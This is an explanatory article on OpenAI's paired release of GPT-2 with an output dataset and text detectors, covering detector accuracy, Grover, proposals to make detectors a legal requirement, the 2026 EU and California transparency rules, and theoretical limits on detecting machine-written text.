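# Releasing Detection Tools with Generative Models: OpenAI's GPT-2 Output Dataset and Detector

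## What OpenAI released with GPT-2 and how the detector worked

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear of misuse, releasing the model in four stages over nine months. During that time OpenAI also published a large collection of the model's outputs and a detector, a program that scores how likely it is that a text came from a generator such as GPT-2. Publishing a generator together with tools or data for detecting its outputs can be called paired release. GPT-2 was an early trial of this idea, versions of which have since become part of European and Californian law.

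### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep out low-quality pages, the company used only those linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users. It named the collection WebText.

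GPT-2 could continue an opening passage coherently for a page or more. Roughly half its attempts were reasonable on well-covered topics such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical ones, and it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI still worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. So in February it released only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the weights of larger versions, the training data and the training code. Releasing weights is hard to undo because anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers thought the limited release was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity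 stunt.

In May OpenAI made the partial release the first step of a plan it called staged release, in which it would release larger versions over time and study the risks between releases. That month it released the version with 355 million parameters, the output dataset and a simple baseline detector. In August it released the 774-million-parameter version and the first edition of a report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). In November it released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and a much stronger detector built on another language model, RoBERTa.

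The dataset contained text from all four sizes of GPT-2, so from May onwards anyone could train a detector on samples from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, six months before the model itself was available. But outsiders had only the samples OpenAI had chosen to generate, and they needed the weights to try other settings or adapt the model to a new subject. Four research partners had access to the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at one of them, the University of Texas at Austin, studied how detectable GPT-2's text remained after such adaptation. Other groups replicated GPT-2 themselves, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them.

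### Sampling methods and the output dataset

How easily a detector catches GPT-2's text depends a good deal on the sampling method, which is separate from the model. At each step, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the sampling method picks one. Suppose the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of" and the vocabulary has only five words. The first column of figures below gives invented probabilities from the model, and the other columns show the result of applying each sampling method to them.

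| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 50% | 70% | 62.5% | 54% |
| coffee | 30% | 25% | 37.5% | 33% |
| water | 12% | 4% | 0 | 13% |
| soup | 5% | 0.7% | 0 | 0 |
| gravel | 3% | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |

Temperature sampling divides the raw scores *u*, from which the model computes its probabilities, by the temperature *t*, so that word *i* gets the probability exp(*u_i*/*t*) / Σ_j exp(*u_j*/*t*). At *t* = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely words. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable words, discards the rest, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100%. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the example, tea and coffee together reach only 80%, so the set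 must also include water.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling because no fixed *k* suits every context. A *k* of 40 includes 39 poor candidates when only one continuation makes sense, and excludes most of the suitable words when there are hundreds. Nucleus sampling instead varies the number of candidates with the model's certainty, from one to about a thousand.

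They also compared the probability GPT-2 assigned to its own text and to human text, using 5,000 passages that continued the openings of WebText documents. Top-k text was more probable than human text because it used likelier words, and it also varied less. Text sampled at temperature 1 was less probable than human text. The model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely words, and although each has only a slim chance of being chosen, together they come up often enough to derail a passage. These opposite differences from human text explain several of the detection results below.

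The output dataset covers two of these methods. It contains 250,000 human-written documents from WebText's held-out test portion, which GPT-2 had not trained on. For each of the four model sizes, OpenAI added 250,000 samples generated at temperature 1 and another 250,000 generated with top-k sampling at *k* = 40, for a total of two million generated texts for training detectors. Each group also has a validation set and a test set of 5,000 texts apiece. A separate folder holds samples from a copy of the largest model that OpenAI had trained further on Amazon product reviews. The file names use the older size labels 117M, 345M, 762M and 1542M for the models that OpenAI elsewhere calls 124M, 355M, 774M and 1.5B.

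### The baseline detectors

All the detectors that OpenAI published are content-based, so they classify a text's origin from its words alone and don't rely on a deliberate mark such as a watermark. A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator places in its output so that a matching tool can find it. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how it was changed. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey from the US standards institute, groups both techniques under provenance tracking.

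The simplest detector came with the dataset in May. It counts every word and every pair of neighbouring words in a document, then scales each count down if the word or pair turns up in many documents, so that "the" weighs little and a rare surname weighs a lot. The technical name for this weighting is TF-IDF. Logistic regression then multiplies each weighted count *x_i* by a coefficient *w_i*, adds up the products, and turns the total into a probability:

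P(machine-made) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σ *w_i* *x_i*)))

Training finds the coefficients and the constant *b* that best separate GPT-2's samples from the WebText documents. The method ignores grammar, meaning, and word order beyond adjacent pairs. Clark, Radford and Wu report its accuracy in notes that accompany the dataset. Humans wrote half the test texts and GPT-2 generated the other half, so random guessing would score 50%.

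| Model | Label in the dataset | Temperature 1 | Top-k 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| 355M | 345M | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| 774M | 762M | 77.2% | 94.4% |
| 1.5B | 1542M | 74.3% | 92.7% |

Accuracy falls as the generator grows, though at temperature 1 almost all of the decline occurs between the second and third sizes. Top-k text is easier to detect at every size, by 6 to 18 points. Clark and colleagues attribute part of that gap to GPT-2 using too few proper nouns and too many pronouns with top-k sampling. This is expected because top-k sampling discards unlikely words, including most names, and a detector that counts words can easily pick up the shift. Developers at the time preferred truncated sampling because it produced better text, so this detector most often caught the outputs that read best. Accuracy was also about 15% lower on documents of 500 characters, the length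 of a long paragraph.

OpenAI also tried a zero-shot detector, which uses an existing language model with no training on labelled examples. It runs a text through GPT-2, adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token, and compares the total with a threshold. Solaiman and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model identified top-k text with 83% to 85% accuracy, while the figure in the dataset's notes is 81.8%. Both figures are lower than the accuracy of a simpler detector based on counts of words and word pairs. Using a larger GPT-2 model as the detector brought little improvement on top-k text, and the smallest model detected the largest one's output about as well as the largest did.

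Another weakness of the threshold is that the right cut-off depends on how the text was sampled. Clark and colleagues found, as Holtzman and colleagues had, that top-k text is more probable than human writing and temperature-1 text is less probable. A cut-off that flags suspiciously predictable text will therefore miss temperature-1 text, and a user who doesn't know the sampling method can't tell whether to look for unusually high or unusually low probability.

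The Amazon samples tested the detectors on product reviews from OpenAI's largest GPT-2 after it had been fine-tuned, or trained further on a narrower body of text. Zero-shot detection, which still used the original GPT-2, fell from 81.8% to 76.2% accuracy on top-k text and by 13 points to 63.2% on temperature-1 text. The word-count detector's accuracy on top-k text fell further, from 92.7% to 70.2%. Clark and colleagues attributed about half of that drop to length, because Amazon reviews are shorter than WebText documents. That leaves roughly 11 points for the change in subject and style.

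### The RoBERTa detector

For the November release, OpenAI started from RoBERTa, a different kind of language model from GPT-2. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) had trained it at Facebook AI and the University of Washington to fill in hidden words. The training procedure, taken from an earlier model called BERT, picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random. It replaces most of them with a blank, swaps a few for random tokens and leaves a few unchanged, and the model has to predict the originals. GPT-2 predicts each word using only the words to its left, whereas RoBERTa uses the words on both sides of the gap. RoBERTa is no use for writing long passages in the usual left-to-right way, but it is well suited to judging existing text.

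RoBERTa had been trained on more than 160 gigabytes of English text, including books, Wikipedia, news and 38 gigabytes of OpenWebText, an imitation of WebText that outsiders had assembled from Reddit links using a similar rule. Its training data therefore included a lot of writing like the human half of OpenAI's data, possibly including some of the same pages. Solaiman and colleagues stress how much RoBERTa differs from GPT-2, and write that the two share neither architecture nor tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). The tokenizer claim seems to conflict with the account by Liu and colleagues, who adopted the byte-based splitting method from the GPT-2 paper, with a vocabulary of about the same size.

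OpenAI turned RoBERTa into a detector by adding a small output layer that gives each text two scores, one for "human" and one for "machine". The higher score determines the verdict. OpenAI then fine-tuned the network on WebText documents labelled as human and outputs of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 labelled as machine. After each batch of texts, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors, without anyone specifying which features the network should look for. OpenAI trained two sizes of RoBERTa this way, a base version with 125 million parameters and a large one with about 355 million. Both are far smaller than the GPT-2 model whose text they were trained to detect.

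The test set contained 5,000 WebText documents and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, none from the training data. Each was 510 tokens long, or around 360 English words. The detector reached about 95% accuracy on text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The word-count baseline reached 74% on text generated with one sampling method and 93% on text generated with the other. OpenAI judged the detector's accuracy too low for it to be used alone.

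An accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, machine text that the detector misses and human text that it wrongly flags as machine-made. The false positive rate measures only the second kind, as a share of all human-written texts. An accuracy of 95% on this test means 500 mistakes in 10,000 texts. The false positive rate could then be anywhere from zero, if all the mistakes were on machine text, to 10%, if they were all on the 5,000 human texts.

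It also depends on how closely the training text matches the text being checked. To measure how well a detector trained on one kind of text works on another, Solaiman and colleagues trained twelve versions of the large detector, one for each combination of four GPT-2 sizes and three sampling methods, and tested each version on all twelve kinds of text. For the nucleus samples, they drew *p* at random between 0.8 and 1.0. The table illustrates the pattern with three of the twelve versions. Each cell gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the four generator sizes.

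| Training samples | Tested on temperature 1 | Tested on top-k 40 | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, 124M model | 85.0–99.2% | 50.2–88.8% | 56.1–94.8% |
| Top-k 40, 1.5B model | 50.0–50.5% | 99.1–99.3% | 63.2–73.5% |
| Nucleus, 1.5B model | 94.4–96.7% | 96.4–97.1% | 96.0–96.9% |

In the middle row, a detector trained on top-k text was almost perfect on top-k text but no better than chance on text from the same models at temperature 1. None of the four versions trained on top-k text scored above 53% there. Such a detector has probably learned that machine text is unusually predictable. Text at temperature 1 is less predictable than human writing, so the detector labels it human, and labeling nearly everything human gets half of a balanced test right. Testing the detector only on the kind of text it was trained on would have missed this failure.

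Training on nucleus samples lowered accuracy on top-k text by two or three points but kept it between 94% and 97% in all tests. The range of *p* probably explains this. At *p* = 1.0, nucleus sampling discards nothing and is the same as sampling at temperature 1, while at 0.8 it excludes many unlikely tokens. The training set therefore included both unpredictable and predictable text, so the detector could not rely on either trait alone.

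Detectors trained on a large model's text worked better on small models' text than the reverse. The version in the first row, trained on text from the smallest GPT-2, scored 99.2% on that model's temperature-1 text but 85.0% on the largest model's. The version trained on nucleus samples from the largest model did slightly better on the smaller models' text than on the largest model's. Someone building a detector with access only to a small model would have been at a disadvantage, which is why the early samples from the 1.5-billion-parameter model were useful.

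OpenAI based the downloadable versions of the detector on these results. It trained both on a mixture of temperature-1 and nucleus samples, according to the instructions for the *GPT-2 Output Detector*. OpenAI also published the training code and a simple web page where a user could paste a text and get a score.

Solaiman and colleagues report that mixing samples from different methods improved detection of text from fine-tuned models, such as the Amazon reviews. They also got small gains from replacing some of the training words with a placeholder, and from running the detector on several sections of a text and combining the results. Fine-tuning RoBERTa worked consistently better than fine-tuning a GPT-2 of the same capacity. This partly contradicted the findings for Grover, a news-writing model from the same year, whose developers held that the best detector of a generator is the generator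 itself.

The detector was less accurate on short texts, passing 90% only at about 100 tokens, or 70 English words. Training it on examples cut to random lengths considerably raised its accuracy on short passages.

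## The case for releasing detection tools with a generator

### Samples before the model

OpenAI's case for releasing detection tools with GPT-2 was mostly about timing. It had described GPT-2 publicly and released the smaller versions, so Solaiman and colleagues assumed that a determined group could rebuild the larger ones whatever OpenAI did, and that withholding them would only delay misuse. OpenAI hoped that during the delay the public would become warier of what it read and researchers would use the early samples to prepare defences.

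OpenAI intended the dataset for training people as well as software. Solaiman and colleagues cite GLTR, a tool by Gehrmann and colleagues that uses a language model to show readers which words in a text are likely or unexpected. It raised untrained readers' accuracy at spotting machine text from 54% to 72%. OpenAI also expected platforms to combine any detector with evidence outside the text, such as how quickly an account posts or how many accounts share an IP address.

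Publishing a detector can help people evade it, because they can test their text against it. OpenAI acknowledged this and released the code anyway. One argument for the release is that samples and a detector help a propagandist much less than the generator's weights would.

The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, one of OpenAI's research partners, argued that even a weak detector can be useful. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white-supremacist manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, Marxist-Leninist texts, and anarchist texts. They ran the models' outputs through the public detector for Grover, a news-writing model. The detector caught a much smaller share of machine texts after fine-tuning, but still labelled nearly all the human texts correctly. The researchers concluded that if such a detector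 flags even 1% or 2% of the texts from one actor or network, investigators have reasonable grounds to suspect the use of a language model.

The argument depends on the detector's false positive rate. Suppose an account posts 1,000 texts and the detector flags 20. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human texts, a human author would get about one flag, and 20 would be practically impossible by chance. If it wrongly flags 2%, a human author would get about 20, so the flags would not be evidence of machine-generated text. The Middlebury test used too small a sample to distinguish these cases well, since a detector that makes no mistakes on 100 human texts could still have a false positive rate of nearly 3%. The "one or two percent" was also hypothetical, not a measured detection rate. The argument further assumes that false positives occur at random, but a person with an unusual style might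 get many of them. It is much more useful to an investigator with thousands of posts from one network than to a teacher with one essay.

### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) went further and argued that developers should release strong generators because a generator is the best detector of its own text. They had built Grover at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, using GPT-2's architecture and 120 gigabytes of news articles. Grover could write the rest of an article from its headline, date and publication. Human raters gave articles from propaganda sites an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and gave Grover's rewrites of them 2.42.

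For the detection experiment, Zellers and colleagues imagined a platform with plenty of real news but few articles from any particular propagandist. They trained each detector on 5,000 articles generated by Grover and 5,000 written by people, then tested it on 8,000 others. The generators used nucleus sampling, and for each pairing of generator and detector the researchers chose the value of *p* that made detection hardest. They turned Grover into a detector by adding an output layer, much as OpenAI later did with RoBERTa. They started from a copy saved earlier in training than the generator, so that the two wouldn't have identical weights.

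| Detector | Parameters | Grover 1.5B text | Grover 355M text | Grover 124M text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355M | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 340M | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover | 124M | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| FastText (counts words and phrases) | 11M | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

The paper's summary compares Grover's 92% with 73% for the best other detectors, although the detailed results put the best of them at 70.1% against the largest generator. More than half of that gap comes from model size. The largest Grover had over four times as many parameters as any other detector, and the 355-million-parameter Grover scored 79.5%, about 9 points above a GPT-2 of the same size. Some of those 9 points may reflect Grover's training on news, since GPT-2 was trained on general web pages. But BERT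 still did worse than Grover after Zellers and colleagues gave it extra training on news.

A Grover detector scored at least 98% against a generator smaller than itself, 90% to 92% against one of its own size, and under 80% against a larger one. A defender with only a small model would therefore have trouble detecting propaganda generated by a larger one.

Zellers and colleagues traced Grover's advantage to the words that nucleus sampling discards. At *p* = 0.96, the generator never picks the least likely words, which together make up 4% of the probability at each step. People sometimes use these words. If the model's probabilities match human writing, the chance that a person writes *n* tokens without using one is *p*^*n*, which is 1.7% for 100 tokens and about one in 700 million for 500. A long text with no such words is therefore almost certainly machine-made. But a detector needs the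 generator's probabilities to identify these words, because another model would exclude different ones.

Turning truncation off doesn't let a propagandist avoid detection. A language model is trained only on human text, so each odd word it generates makes the article less like its training data, and the article drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. Detection was hardest between heavy truncation and none, at values of *p* from about 0.94 to 0.98. The hardest value was considerably lower for BERT than for a Grover detector of similar size. Zellers and colleagues suggested that this was probably because BERT can't locate Grover's cut-off, but they didn't test this directly.

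"Defending Against Neural Fake News" estimated that the largest Grover model cost $10,000 for data and $25,000 for training, so a serious propagandist could afford to build one. Keeping Grover private would then mainly deprive defenders of their best detector. Zellers and colleagues shared the models with researchers and planned a public release. They suggested that platforms scan news articles on upload and have people check the results, since the detector might flag real news.

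Another of their experiments supports releasing smaller models early. When a detector had only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover to learn from, its accuracy stayed near 50%. Filling the rest of the training set with articles from a smaller Grover raised accuracy to around 78%. With several thousand articles from the largest model, accuracy reached about 92%.

One of OpenAI's two replies was that the best detector need not be the generator, since RoBERTa had beaten a GPT-2 of equal size at detection. This weakens the case for releasing weights as a defence. If a different model can detect the generator's text, defenders mainly need samples, which a developer can publish while keeping the generator private. Zellers and colleagues may still be right about Grover, because they tested a different generator and compared it with BERT, an older model than RoBERTa.

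They need samples from the right generator, though. Solaiman and colleagues cite work at Facebook AI Research in which detectors transferred well between models of similar size trained on similar data, but much worse when the training data differed.

The other reply was that releasing a generator enables misuse as well as defence, and that the detector platforms gain still makes mistakes. The argument for releasing Grover is strongest where propagandists would soon have an equivalent model anyway, because otherwise release would give them one.

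### Detection as a legal condition of release

OpenAI and the Grover team both left it to the developer to decide whether to release a detector. In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) proposed requiring one. An organisation would have to demonstrate a reliable way to detect a foundation model's output before releasing the model to the public, and then offer the detector free to everyone. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT.) The paper's twelve authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

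They compare the rule to food labelling. Shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but in particular settings their need is strong enough to justify making producers tell them. Similarly, a teacher needs to know how much of an essay a student wrote, and a patient may want to know how carefully a doctor has checked written advice. Laws requiring people to label the AI content they share don't help when people ignore them, so readers need a way to check for themselves.

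Knott and colleagues put the duty on developers because they expect detection from content alone to fail as generators improve. They think reliable detection will require changes to the generator that only its developer can make. A developer could add watermarks, or keep a private log of everything the model produces and search it for matches, as plagiarism checkers do. They think logging deserves more attention, but they want the law to require reliable detection without specifying a method.

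The duty to provide a detector would fall on the relatively few developers of foundation models, not on the many companies that build products on them. Models used only inside one client company would be exempt. A detector would give a probability with a margin of uncertainty, mark the suspect parts of longer texts, and give no result for very short ones. So that users don't have to query each detector separately, a company, non-profit or regulator would run a service that combines the detectors for the most popular generators.

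The article answers several objections:

- **Evasion.** Paraphrasing software can defeat watermarks, and Knott and colleagues expect effective attacks on logs too. The law should therefore require a detector that is reliable against the attacks current at the time, which each developer would have to demonstrate before release.
- **Cost.** Detectors could carry advertising, smaller firms could build on open-source tools, and governments could fund research. Developers also need detectors themselves, because models can deteriorate when they train repeatedly on machine-made text.
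- **Errors.** Every detector will make mistakes in both directions. Regulators would set the acceptable rates and revise them as the technology changes, and developers would test on texts the detector had not seen in training.
- **Open models.** Most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones. If those comply, their licences can require later versions to comply as well, and developers could make the detection features hard to remove. State-backed groups would ignore the law, and ordinary policing would have to deal with them.

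The answer on open models is the least convincing. A developer can't log text that other people generate on their own computers, and anyone who has the weights can use a sampling program that adds no watermark. OpenAI released GPT-2 as an open model. The answer on errors also leaves the hardest decision for later, because the proposal doesn't set a maximum error rate for a model to go on sale.

### The European and Californian rules of 2026

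The European Union has since adopted part of this idea. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, which accompanied a code published on 10 June. Companies may choose to sign the code to show that they comply, but signing is not conclusive proof.

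Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues wrote the code itself, which has the same title. Dino Pedreschi, the second author of the 2023 proposal, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the section for providers. Signatories must apply both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to most images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. Signatories may also log outputs, the method that Knott and colleagues wanted to see more of, but logging alone isn't enough to comply with the code.

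They must also provide a free detector for their own marks and open it to the public wherever people may encounter the content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but they may never charge regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other groups. For plain text, where watermarks are less reliable, a provider may limit access to verified experts. A company that withdraws a detector must replace it with one that still recognises older content, or give the old one to the authorities. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through a shared service like the one Knott and colleagues described.

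The code makes content-based detection optional. Bontcheva and colleagues call it forensic detection and write that such methods "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector is one of these methods, so publishing a modern equivalent would not satisfy the code. Providers may still offer one for content that has lost its marks, and may restrict its results to verified experts.

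The rules also differ from the 2023 proposal on who must act. Knott and colleagues wanted to bind the developers of underlying models and exempt the companies that build on them. The Act instead applies its marking duty to finished AI systems, and a developer that releases only a model can follow the code voluntarily. The code encourages but does not require signatories that develop models to build in watermarking and supply detectors "prior to the model's placement on the market", which is close to paired release. For open-source systems and models, the documentation need only advise users against removing the metadata marks.

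By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate.

California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on 2 August 2026. It originally required any provider with more than a million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool" that people could use to check whether the provider's own system had created or altered an image, video or audio recording. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that a company whose system generates only text can meet the act's definition of a provider, but none of the act's duties apply to text. An amended draft of the 2024 bill, which LegiScan published as *CA SB942*, would have made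 the tool cover text too.

The state revised the act within weeks through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. SB 1000 removes the million-user threshold, so the act now covers much smaller providers. It also renames the detector a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because the tool must read a hidden disclosure that providers must embed in each file. The disclosure identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, and it must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers may now use another company's tool and place reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use. The tool still covers only images, video and audio.

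SB 1000 also deals with companies that license a generator and then alter it so that it no longer complies. A provider that learns of this has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the company, which then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. Providers have no duty to look for such changes.

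## The case against relying on detection

### Errors when machine text is rare

In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a deployed detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. Its methods then had accuracies in the low to mid 90% range, and the RoBERTa detector it released in November reached about 95%. The gap matters because people may have written most of the texts a platform checks, so even a small error rate could wrongly flag many of them.

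Suppose a platform checks a million texts, 1% of them machine-made, and the detector makes errors equally often on human and machine texts. At a 5% error rate, it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine texts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. At a 0.1% error rate, 91% are correct. The last column of the table gives the percentage of correct flags when a quarter of the texts are machine-made.

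| Error rate | Machine texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Correct flags, 1% machine text | Correct flags, 25% machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 86% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% | 99.97% |

Real detectors rarely miss machine text and flag human text at the same rate, and whoever runs one can change the balance by moving the threshold. If 1% of texts were machine-written, and a detector caught half of those but flagged 0.01% of human texts, 98% of the texts it flagged would be machine-written. When machine text is this rare, the false positive rate therefore matters much more than overall accuracy. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, considers even a 1% false positive rate too high for many uses, including spam detection and education.

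Detectors that report a percentage have the same problem, though it is harder to see. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that a score such as "98% AI-generated" is a probability only if one assumes that a particular share of texts are machine-made. If the developer calibrated the detector on equal numbers of human and machine texts, but only 1% of the texts being checked are machine-made, a text that scores 98% has about a 33% chance of being machine-made.

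This objection has lost some force since 2019, because machine text is no longer rare in some places. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to crawlers had AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. That estimate still had to be corrected for the detector's errors, and for the years before commercial language models, the raw counts were substantially higher than the corrected ones. Some newer detectors also make fewer false accusations. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), two commercial detectors flagged very few of the essays written before ChatGPT.

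A platform can also treat a flag as a reason to check a text further, rather than as proof that a machine wrote it. In the example with 5% errors, it could check the 59,000 flagged texts, about 6% of the total, which include 95% of the machine text. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review covering images and video, recommends using detection to trigger this kind of check. But the people checking need other evidence, since untrained people are poor at recognising machine text by reading it.

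### Help for people who want to avoid detection

A public detector also helps the people it is meant to catch, as OpenAI acknowledged. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing research helps defenders more than attackers.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether an effective defence exists, how many people will work on one after publication, and how much it costs to deploy everywhere.

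Software flaws usually meet these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates install it. Security researchers therefore tend to publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. OpenAI borrowed this idea when it described staged release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Flaws in door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building.

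Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to defend against than software flaws because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, which is a useful habit that a software update can't remove. Warning the public about machine-written text can also do harm, because people may start to distrust true reports.

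Shevlane and Dafoe also don't think detection generally solves the problem. The Grover team had found that an attacker with access to its detector could produce text that was harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many examples of the new text. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. Some detectors would also be impractical to deploy. Catching fake voices, for instance, might require monitoring everyone's calls. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research is bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases", though they don't consider its other benefits.

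Their framework also supports a reply on behalf of OpenAI. The company had published GPT-2's outputs in May, and a capable attacker could have trained a private detector on them. Withholding the finished detector in November would mainly have hindered attackers with little skill. It would also have left teachers and small websites without one, while large platforms could have built their own. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can make a release favour defence by preparing defensive tools and publishing those selectively.

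Restricting access to a detector is a compromise, and the EU code allows it for some text detectors. Evaders get fewer chances to experiment, and the operator can retrain the detector as evasion changes, whereas copies that people have already downloaded stay the same. But the public has to rely on whoever has access.

### Generators that write more like people

Solaiman and colleagues expected content-based detection to become insufficient in the limit where generated text has the same statistical distribution as human writing. In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a mathematical bound based on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text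 does. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

A detector with a fixed threshold flags one such set of texts. Its detection rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The survey *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives the highest possible AUROC as 0.5 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of machine and human text. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.595. At that distance, a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of human texts could catch at most 10.1% of machine texts.

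The bound applies to every detector, but it only matters much when TV is small. A detector's results give a minimum for TV. OpenAI's detector was 95% accurate on a balanced test of GPT-2 text, so its two error rates added up to about 10%. TV must then have been at least about 0.9 for texts of that length, and at 0.9 the bound still allows an AUROC of up to 0.995.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine several texts from one source. Suppose that 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts have a certain trait, and that nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and a guess based on one text is right 55% of the time. Checking whether most texts from the same source have the trait gives the right answer about 84% of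 the time with 100 texts and about 96% of the time with 300.

In their theorem, δ is the TV for single texts and ε is the desired AUROC. The number of independent texts needed is on the order of:

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.95, the formula gives about 300, though the theorem does not specify a constant factor. A second theorem covers texts that depend on one another and requires more of them. Longer texts also help, because each sentence is another sample.

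Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea by having language models continue news articles and Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens. The AUROC of existing detectors, including OpenAI's two RoBERTa versions, rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the detectors received more text. In another test, the estimated AUROC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences. The second result probably exaggerates how detectable the text was, because most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample of 500 passages and so would separate almost any two collections of writing.

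Like the Middlebury researchers' argument, this reply works for an account with many posts, if they are all by a person or all by a machine, but not for a single essay. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) leaves open whether detection can improve without extra samples.

### Models from other developers

Even with a published detector for GPT-2, OpenAI couldn't stop others from building similar generators. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a replication of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. It had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus free computing from Google. Leahy planned to release the weights on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

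According to Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with the people involved, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute persuaded Leahy that staged release could help establish caution as a norm before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy's replication also turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. His *Addendum* gives its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as 43.8 on one standard collection, compared with 18.7 for OpenAI's model.

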